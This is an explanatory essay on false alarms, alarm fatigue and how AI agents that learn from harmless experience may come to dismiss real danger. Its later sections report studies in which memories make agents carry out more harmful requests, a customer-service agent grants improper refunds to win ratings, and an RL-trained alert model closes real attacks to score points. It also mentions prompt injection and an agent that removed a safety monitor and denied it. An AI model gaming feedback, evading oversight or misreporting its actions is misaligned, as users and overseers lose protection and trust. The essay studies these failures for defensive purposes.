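Petrov later said in interviews that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since a strike with only five would invite retaliation while leaving most Soviet weapons intact. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Operators who checked the satellite images could not see a missile, and ground radar had not confirmed one. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because radar could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon. Petrov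 said he had not been certain the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even.

Most of these reasons concerned the particular warning he faced. A report of five launches is much more likely to come from a faulty satellite than from a planned attack, so the number was evidence of a false alarm. NASA's managers, by contrast, relied heavily on the fact that earlier flights had survived.

An unnecessary escalation was also far more dangerous for Petrov than at the gas plant, where it wastes $20 of an operator's time. Reporting the launches as real could have helped to start a nuclear war. A rule of escalating whenever in doubt works only when escalation is much safer than dismissal. Petrov did tell his superiors that the alarm had sounded and that he thought it was false, so they could still question his judgment. An agent whose escalations can set off drastic action could likewise report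 the alarm together with its doubts.

### What accident reports cannot measure

If Petrov's warning had been real, historians might now describe the same reasoning as complacency. People judge decisions partly by how they turned out. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study in which pilots read about other pilots who took off in identical conditions. The participants thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than those who had uneventful flights, and they judged pilots who had close calls much like those who had uneventful flights. Accident investigators are prone to the same bias because they know the outcome before they start. Vaughan tried to limit it by using records from the time to reconstruct how the danger had looked to the engineers, but chose the case because the shuttle had exploded.

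Looking only at failures can hide a pattern as well as exaggerate one. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather damaged O-rings. They compared only the flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage, which made the link to temperature clear. Rings were damaged on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, compared with all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

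Studies of normalization have a similar gap, because hardly anyone investigates the warnings that organisations dismiss correctly. Suppose investigators find an earlier dismissed warning in 90% of accidents. That would suggest that dismissing warnings is dangerous only if such dismissals were less common in operations that went well. At NASA, they may have been very common on successful missions too. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and engineers found anomalies on many parts after every mission. Most of these anomalies did not lead to the loss of a shuttle, and grounding the fleet for each one would have stopped all launches.

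These investigations can show in detail how a particular failure happened, but not how often a dismissed warning leads to disaster or where an agent should set its threshold. The Tempe logs establish that the software delayed its response and discarded evidence. This finding doesn't depend on the rate of false alarms, and engineers can look for both faults in other systems.

### From organisations to agents

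In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly treat the output of language models as reliable, even though it is unpredictable and attackers can manipulate it, for example through prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their controls or stop having people check the model's actions. In Rehberger's view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

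The essay argues by analogy and does not measure how often companies behave this way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), a blog post that quotes the essay at length, also describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards. That is broader than what Vaughan found at NASA, where people followed the procedures while what counted as acceptable risk changed. A company that audits only whether its staff and agents follow the rules could miss that kind of change.

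Rehberger writes about organisations that trust agents too much, so only part of the argument applies to an agent that learns to distrust alarms. Both make the same statistical mistake, which is to treat a run of good outcomes as evidence about a rare danger. The agent's standard for acceptable risk can also drift, as an organisation's does. If developers retrain the agent on its own earlier dismissals, or if it consults notes about alarms it has previously accepted, each decision can become the precedent for a slightly riskier one.

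Vaughan's explanation also depends on conditions that a single agent may not have, such as a shared work culture and poor communication between layers of management. An agent's behaviour is easier to compare over time because engineers can save an early version and run it on the same alarms as the current one, whereas NASA could not test how its 1977 staff would have judged the erosion of 1985.

The two problems can reinforce each other. A company that sees few reported misses may stop reviewing the alarms its agent dismisses. With one-sided feedback, the agent's mistakes then stay hidden, so its record looks better than it is and the company has even less reason to check.

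## What frequent false alarms do to the people who receive them

An agent could avoid many misses by escalating more often, but each false alarm may make the people who receive it less likely to act on the next alarm. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a book about it in 1984, and researchers have since looked for it among nurses, people in the path of tornadoes and, recently, users of AI agents.

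### Responding in proportion to reliability

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) summarises laboratory research by Bliss (1995) in which people responded to alarms about as often as they believed the alarms were real. Someone who believed that a quarter of alarms were real would respond to about a quarter of them.

This habit, called probability matching, makes people miss real events. Unless they can tell real alarms from false ones, responding to a quarter of the alarms catches only a quarter of the real events. If one alarm is worth a response, so is every other alarm with the same probability and stakes. At the gas plant, an operator who did this would check one alarm in 10,000, or about one every 100 days. Even if the agent correctly escalated every lone alarm, it would prevent almost nothing, because the operator would ignore nearly all of them.

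### Hospital monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. Of about 2.56 million alarms, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% false. Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

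Some of the false alarms happened because the monitor misread a weak signal from one electrode lead when another lead was clear. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all available leads, which would improve sensitivity instead of just raising the alarm threshold.

Alarm fatigue occurs when people become less responsive to alarms because they hear so many. Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported case from 2010 in which a patient died after their heart stopped. Several low-heart-rate alarms had sounded beforehand, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Staff also silence alarms without checking the patient, or switch them off permanently.

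Training nurses to manage alarms helps a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms, for example by silencing or ignoring them without looking for the cause. After the nurses received a training manual, the share fell to 53.1%. These figures don't measure harm, because ignoring a false alarm may hurt nobody. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers have no agreed measure of alarm fatigue and don't know how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

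### Tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher, with other factors held constant. Casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, so this is indirect evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings.

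Later studies asked people what they had done. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed residents within a month of a severe storm. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 residents of southeastern states and found that the actual ratio predicted neither protective action nor how common people thought false alarms were. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, which may have made an effect harder to detect. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) concludes that it is still debatable whether the effect exists.

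These surveys may be a poor guide to how alarm operators respond. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. The gas plant's operator investigates about 100 alarms a day and learns the result of each, and so has far more opportunity to lose confidence in the alarms.

Forecasters can also reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that US forecasters had raised their threshold for warnings without becoming more skilled. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that moving the threshold in either direction would not have reduced casualties, because the harm from extra false alarms was about equal to the benefit of earlier warnings. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms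 and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service.

### How a 1% error rate overwhelms reviewers

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses language models to check the tools' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 of these evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a false factual claim or the mishandling of a student in crisis. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. Over six months, the company's evaluators raised 140,000 flags in 2.5 million evaluations. A second language model re-examined the flags and confirmed only 6% of them.

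The researchers conclude that, as with the gas sensor, even a 1% false-positive rate overwhelms analysts with false alarms once real failures become rare. If 1 response in 10,000 contained a certain failure, about 99% of the flags from an evaluator with that rate would be false. Using many evaluators makes this worse. If 21 evaluators each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, and their errors were independent, 19% of those responses would receive at least one flag.

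The team chose the best model for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear, material failures counted. It also ran most evaluators several times on the same response and raised a main alert only if every run found a failure. Requiring every run to agree could easily cause misses. If each run caught 95% of real failures and the runs' errors were independent, all five of five runs would catch a given failure only 77% of the time.

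To guard against over-correction, the team wrote 570 examples of severe, unambiguous failures. The company would deploy an evaluator for the most critical categories, such as student safety, only if it caught every one of its examples. The team used a separate set of 2,482 test cases to measure how often the evaluators raised flags.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
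| Flags that were correct | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, range across evaluators | 73.3–100% | 100% |

The evaluators became better at telling real failures from harmless responses, making more correct flags and far fewer false ones. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the team tuned the evaluators on the same test cases and checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand.

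The severe examples also rule out only large losses in detection. The smallest set had 12 examples, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Subtle failures may be harder to catch than these deliberately obvious ones. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the unanimity rule suitable for deciding what analysts should study, but not for front-line moderation. The rule would be just as unsuitable for an agent whose misses could be catastrophic.

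### Approving what an agent wants to do

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command, and these requests can also become routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users had stopped reading the requests.

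The August article describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated reviewer.

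Testers refused less often as requests accumulated, which is consistent with alarm fatigue. But about 83% of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue from that session explains only part of the failure.

As users gain experience with an agent, they tend to choose to receive fewer approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. Intervening may work for a mistake that develops slowly, but not for a single command that deletes a database.

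Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The researchers think the drop in comments points to habit more than justified trust, but they had no measure of code quality, and reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the agents had improved.

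Reviewers may lose skill as well as attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems erodes the skills people need to supervise them.

Automatic approval has contributed to agents harming users' files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of such harm. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

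Careless approvals can also mislead an agent that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure instead of trust. An agent that takes each approval as evidence of safety would then learn to treat an action as safe even if the person who approved it never checked it.

### How the cost compares with a miss

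At the gas plant, a missed leak does as much harm as 250,000 interruptions of the operator, if an interruption does no harm beyond the time it takes. That time can still add up when an alarm reaches many people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and that this time was worth $2.7 billion a year.

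The larger harm is that people respond less well to later alarms. Suppose plant operators behaved like Anthropic's testers and caught 17% of real leaks early in a shift, but only 5% after 50 alarms. Late in the shift, escalating a lone alarm would save $25 on average and cost $20, so it would be barely better than dismissing it. If the agent read the second detector's log first, it would escalate about one alarm a day and still pass on 99% of leaks. With so few alarms, the operator would keep catching leaks at the early-shift rate, which is more than three times the rate after 50 alarms. Trained operators should do much better than the testers at both stages, but a plant could measure its own rates and repeat the calculation.

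Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms is worthwhile only if misses don't do too much harm. In tests reported in March, the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage automated reviewer, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the second stage would be worthwhile only if a miss did less than about 7,800 times as much harm as a wrong block. Many coding mistakes would meet that condition, but a gas leak would not. The miss rates are also uncertain, because they come from only 52 real cases.

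### Batching, graded urgency and stated reasons

Batching combines several requests into one decision. The best evidence for it is that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may give a plan more thought because it covers many steps. But they may also reject it because they prefer another design, rather than because they noticed a danger. Batching suits only requests that can wait, so it would not work for a possible gas leak. Permission granted in advance for a whole category of requests may not fit the situation in which the agent later uses it, as Michael and Roesner found in an analysis cited by *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

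Graded urgency has stronger support from field evidence. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson et al., 2025) analysed 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. A one-second delay was associated with 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but with fewer than five for low-severity ones. Grading therefore seems to protect the response to urgent alarms when staff are busy. But a quarter of the low-severity alarms waited more than 14 minutes, so a real emergency mistakenly graded low-severity could wait too long. MagicSchool similarly sends cases to a lower-priority list, rather than discarding them, when its evaluator's runs disagree.

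The evidence for stating reasons is weaker. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which people update their beliefs about a threat and then decide whether to obey an evacuation order. Announcing drills in advance helps in this model because people who know that the authority announces its drills have more reason to believe an unannounced order.

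In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the approval request gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should state whether an action can be undone and carry a stronger warning if it can't. However, Anthropic's testers could see the text of a clearly dangerous command and most still approved it, so a better explanation may do little for someone who has stopped reading.

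## Experiments on agents that learn from benign experience

False alarms also affect the agent that passes them on, because it learns from the answers it gets. To test this directly, researchers could tell an agent many times that a signal was false, then put a real event behind the same signal and compare the agent's response with that of a copy that had received no such reports. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, although the literature is growing quickly and one may have been missed. Researchers have tested related questions. Some have observed language models making repeated choices that carry a rare loss. Others have checked whether agents handle danger worse after they store harmless experience in a written memory or train on it.

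### Rare losses within one session

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times. Option A always earned 0 points. Option B earned 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points. Choosing B resembles dismissing an alarm, which usually saves a little effort but occasionally does great harm. The models saw the results of both options after each choice, so their mistakes cannot be explained by seeing only the results of the option they chose.

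The models chose B in 74 to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and on how the researchers presented the history, while people chose it in 71%. In a second task, B usually lost 1 point and occasionally gained 10, so its average result was slightly positive. Models chose it in 14 to 49% of rounds and people in 28%. Giving too little weight to the rare outcome would produce both results, but a taste for risk would not.

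The models rarely chose B immediately after a 10-point loss, but one round later they had mostly gone back to it. Across all the tasks, 78 to 91% of their choices matched the rule of picking whichever option had the better outcome in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices. People's caution was weakest three rounds after a loss and then grew again over many later rounds, perhaps because they were looking for patterns in the outcomes.

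The mistake was minor in this game, since choosing B every time loses only 10 points on average over 100 rounds. The same rule would be disastrous at the gas plant, because an agent that followed it would escalate only the alarm that came right after a real leak. If leaks are independent, that alarm is no more likely to be real than any other, so the agent would catch about 1 leak in 10,000.

Showing the models their complete record before every choice did not reliably help. Gemini chose B less often with the record than in an ordinary chat (74% compared with 85%), but GPT-4o mini chose it more often (90% compared with 82%). Both models could have worked out from the record which option had the better average.

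Other models of that period did better in a different game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested five models on the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer the largest immediate rewards but are worse in the long run because of their penalties. All five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, learned to avoid the bad decks better than 120 people did. This shows that language models can learn from occasional penalties within a session, at least when the penalties come often enough to show up in the record. In a separate betting task, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices and found that all five language models underestimated the chance of unlikely outcomes, more strongly than people did. The least likely outcomes in that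 task still had a 10% chance.

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, use a record of outcomes more accurately than conversational models do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles, described either by their odds or by a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a player who maximises the average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. Replacing the odds with a list of payoffs changed the conversational models' choices greatly and those of the leading reasoning models only moderately. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. However, most of the smaller reasoning models also chose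 less well from a list than from stated odds.

Ge and colleagues asked for single choices without feedback, and their gambles did not focus on rare losses. Better arithmetic would help the gas agent only if its record contained a leak. Otherwise, the agent would still need outside evidence to set its prior.

A related experiment found a different weakness in newer models, which were slower than people to abandon an option that had stopped winning. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 play 250 rounds of a game in which the better of two options changed without notice. In most phases, one option won 80% of the time and the other 20%. People switched options after about half of their losses, GPT-5.2 and Gemini after 21 to 24%, and DeepSeek after 4%. When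 the phases came in a fixed order, people kept choosing the old option for about 3 rounds after a change, GPT-5.2 and Gemini for about 7, and DeepSeek for nearly 20.

Ignoring a single loss is often sensible when the better option loses a fifth of the time. In one version of the game, Gemini won almost as many rounds as people did (136 compared with 137), even though it was slower to notice changes. An operator looking only at the total score would miss that weakness. At the gas plant, the same slowness could lead an agent to keep discounting a sensor after it had been repaired. However, Wang and colleagues required one-letter answers, so the models could not explain their reasoning, and wins and losses were equal in size. A model that can reason at length might respond very differently to one catastrophic loss.

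### Memories of harmless tasks

*The Memory Trap*, discussed earlier, found that permission to skip one question could turn into a standing rule in an agent's notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become less careful even without such permission. The agents saved short lessons from harmless tasks, such as using shopping sites and forums or moving objects around a simulated house. Before each new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant lessons and added them to its instructions, while the underlying model's weights stayed fixed.

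The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests the agents carried out, first without the memories and then with them.

| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
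| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

BrowserART has only 100 requests, so the rise for Claude amounts to six requests and could be due to chance. But harmful compliance rose in all 21 comparisons, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

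Long prompts can also make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the memories with an equal length of extra general instructions. They ran this test on a second memory system, which adds lessons as the agent works. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests at the start, 51% with memories and 38% with the longer instructions. The other four models in the control showed the same pattern. The content of the memories therefore seems to matter more than their length. The control was imperfect because the longer instructions added clarifications and constraints that might have made the agents more careful. Two of the models did better on the household requests with the longer instructions than they had at the start.

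The memories seem harmless. In one example, the agent was asked to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The lessons it retrieved advised it to concentrate on the objects it needed, to find an object before using it, and not to worry if a plan contained unnecessary steps. This advice is reasonable but doesn't mention danger. Zhao and colleagues argue that such lessons teach an agent how to complete tasks but not when to stop.

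Human annotators examined the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and their findings mostly support this explanation. They attributed most cases to lessons about how to carry out tasks. In a minority, the memories mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly, so the agent may have looked safe before only because it could not produce a usable plan. These formatting cases made up at most 17% of the total on BrowserART, but 18 to 39% on the household requests. Part of the rise in the table's last column may therefore reflect greater competence rather than less caution.

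In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons from memory at a time carried out more harmful requests than agents that retrieved one or three. As Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, the share of harmful requests it carried out on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The increase was small, but it happened without anyone trying to mislead the agent.

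Zhao and colleagues also added memories from 50 harmful tasks. Memories of refusing such tasks largely prevented the rise in harmful compliance, even alongside memories of carrying them out. But the agent also began to refuse some harmless tasks, so it completed fewer of them. This looks like a change in threshold, like the one that bursts of common targets produced in the early experiments on people, though the researchers did not measure sensitivity separately. If a gas plant's agent had a few memories of real leaks, it might likewise catch more leaks but escalate more false alarms.

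The comparison with alarms is loose, because an agent that refuses a harmful request detects danger in what a user wants, while the gas agent has to detect danger in the plant. Memories of completed tasks also make an agent more likely to act, but escalating an alarm is itself an action, so this bias might not lead the gas agent to dismiss alarms. The greater concern is that an agent may repeat whatever earned approval before, which at the plant would usually mean dismissing the alarm.

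### Repeating what earned approval

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this tendency more directly. They call it "misevolution" when an agent that improves itself through experience develops harmful behaviour nobody intended. In one experiment, they wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request.

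The closest that any of the memory experiments comes to a missed alarm is a medical case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to stay calm and breathe deeply, the kind of answer that had been well received before. With the memories, the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the organisation in about 72% of cases on average, and GPT-5 did so least often. Without the memories, none of them did. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to make past success a bad guide, so these figures show how strongly a misleading record can influence an agent, but not how often real work would produce one.

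The researchers also let a customer service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until about the sixtieth conversation, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A plant that tested its agent once a month could miss a change this abrupt.

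Memories can also make an agent less careful at tasks unlike those that produced them. After a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked, it refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, so it still did not fulfil many of the requests it had stopped refusing. Instructing the agent to treat memories as references instead of rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

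Experience can affect an agent's notes, the tools it writes and the procedures it follows. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a program to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list of types of detail that included names and phone numbers. The agent later reused the program on medical records, where the program left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. A gas agent could make a similar mistake if it wrote a filter for alarms during welding and then applied it while contractors were digging.

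In another experiment, software searched for the sequence of steps that scored best on ordinary programming problems. The winning procedure generated three answers and combined them. It also reduced the system's refusals of requests for harmful code from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful. If a plant optimised its agent's procedure for speed and agreement with operators, the search might remove the step that opens the second detector's log, since that step almost never changes the outcome.

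### Training on harmless experience

Training a model on new examples can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training changes weights that the old abilities also depend on, and if the data contain no examples of the old task, nothing corrects the damage. An agent that retrains on its recent work risks this when dangerous cases are rare. The gas plant has about 3,000 alarms a month, so if 1 in 10,000 is real, about three months in four contain no leak. An agent retrained each month on that month's alarms would usually train only on false ones.

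Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, benign examples could weaken its safety training and make it more willing to answer harmful requests. People chose the training data in that study, whereas Shao and colleagues examined models that generate their own.

The Absolute-Zero models set themselves programming problems and trained on their attempts to solve them. All the models became less safe, although none of the problems involved anything harmful. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the customer service agent's memory. Some of these models started without the safety training that a commercial chatbot receives, so they had less caution to lose. A short round of safety training afterwards restored only part of the safety that one model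 had lost.

The same study includes an agent that learns to operate a computer by practising tasks it has recently failed. After this practice, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided clicking on phishing websites. The phishing result resembles a missed alarm more closely than most of the evidence on harmful requests does, because the user's request was harmless and the danger came from the environment.

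### Training measured by missed attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measures missed events directly. As well as testing commercial models, it describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide which security alerts an analyst should see. The training data were 1,208 correctly labeled alerts from simulated networks. In one version of the experiment, the training data left out ten types of attack that then appeared in the test. The model first learned to reproduce correct answers through supervised training. It then received either reinforcement learning, in which its own answers were scored, or a second round of supervised training.

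| Training | Familiar attacks closed | New types of attack closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |
| Two supervised passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |

After reinforcement learning, the model closed more alerts of every kind, which is what a higher threshold for escalation would produce. The second supervised pass instead made the model more sensitive, since it closed fewer attacks and just as many false alarms.

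The scoring rule probably explains this. For its verdicts, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned nothing if it was false and half a point if it was an attack. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and reviewing it earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. At the gas plant, an agent that learned this threshold would close an alarm even after a second detector had fired, when the chance of a leak is about 1 in 100.

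Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five did not consistently reduce misses. In two runs with the larger penalty, the model closed 43% and 70% of the new types of attack, compared with 57% and 68% in the matching runs without it. This is partly because the training method scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same alert. If those answers consist only of closures and reviews, the relative scores depend on which kind scored higher but not by how much. The plant's cost ratio of 250,000 would drop out of the calculation in the same way.

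Reinforcement learning does not always make a model miss more attacks. It reduced the share of attacks wrongly closed from 27% to 16% when the training data covered every type of attack in the test. That result comes from a single run, and every run had few effective updates, so the scoring-rule explanation remains a hypothesis. Detection worsened most for attacks missing from the training data, and a rare catastrophe is likely to be missing too.

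Every alert in this experiment also had a correct label, including those the model closed. An agent that learns from one-sided feedback would have no such labels for the alerts it closed.

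## Tests of when language models escalate

A language model's developer trains it on when to ask, object or stop before a plant gives it any alarms. OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision, says that models need good judgment in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. An alarm the operator didn't anticipate is such a situation.

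### What OpenAI wants its models to do

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's revised Model Spec states that GPT should let authorised people monitor it, correct it and shut it down. It should also pause or stop when told to. If it notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, or disagrees with an authorised decision, it should raise the concern through a legitimate channel where one exists. A gas-monitoring agent that thought an operator was wrong to ignore an alarm could therefore object, but should not secretly work around the decision.

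Neither that report nor KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade account, mentions a rule for an operator who has dismissed a signal as noise. The closest are the new rules on memory, which say GPT should remember earlier corrections so that users don't have to repeat them. But it should not treat a request made in one context as a standing preference unless the user says it is one, and it should separate what the user said from what it inferred. An operator who reports a false alarm caused by welding should not have to explain the next one from the same job. But the agent should not conclude that sensor B is always wrong, as the agents in *The Memory Trap* might have.

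Two of OpenAI's examples apply to alarms. In one, which KIberblick describes, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. A gas agent that routinely dismisses alarms during welding could likewise ask before dismissing an alarm after the contractors start digging. In the other, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because ordering it at once would ignore the earlier request and refusing outright would take that request too far. An agent told "Stop sending me these" could ask whether that includes alarms that coincide with a pressure drop.

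*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that a model which aims only to win approval in the moment lets people down in situations they had not foreseen. OpenAI also warns that a model acting on its own private theory of a person's wishes would weaken that person's control. The agent should therefore tell the operator what they may have overlooked, leave the decision to them, and give explicit instructions priority over preferences it has inferred. If the plant's engineers have told it to escalate whenever two detectors fire, it should keep doing so even after a long run of "false" replies.

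Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The bank-details example is open to this criticism because changed details are a familiar sign of fraud. It is harder to say what an agent should do when an operator has been right about the last 10,000 alarms and nothing about the next one looks unusual. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

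These documents describe how models are meant to behave, but models do not always behave that way, so a plant would have to test what a model actually does. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before publishing the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

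### Inferring a model's threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, would pass a decision to a human. In the main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. The researchers had records of what people had decided in each case.

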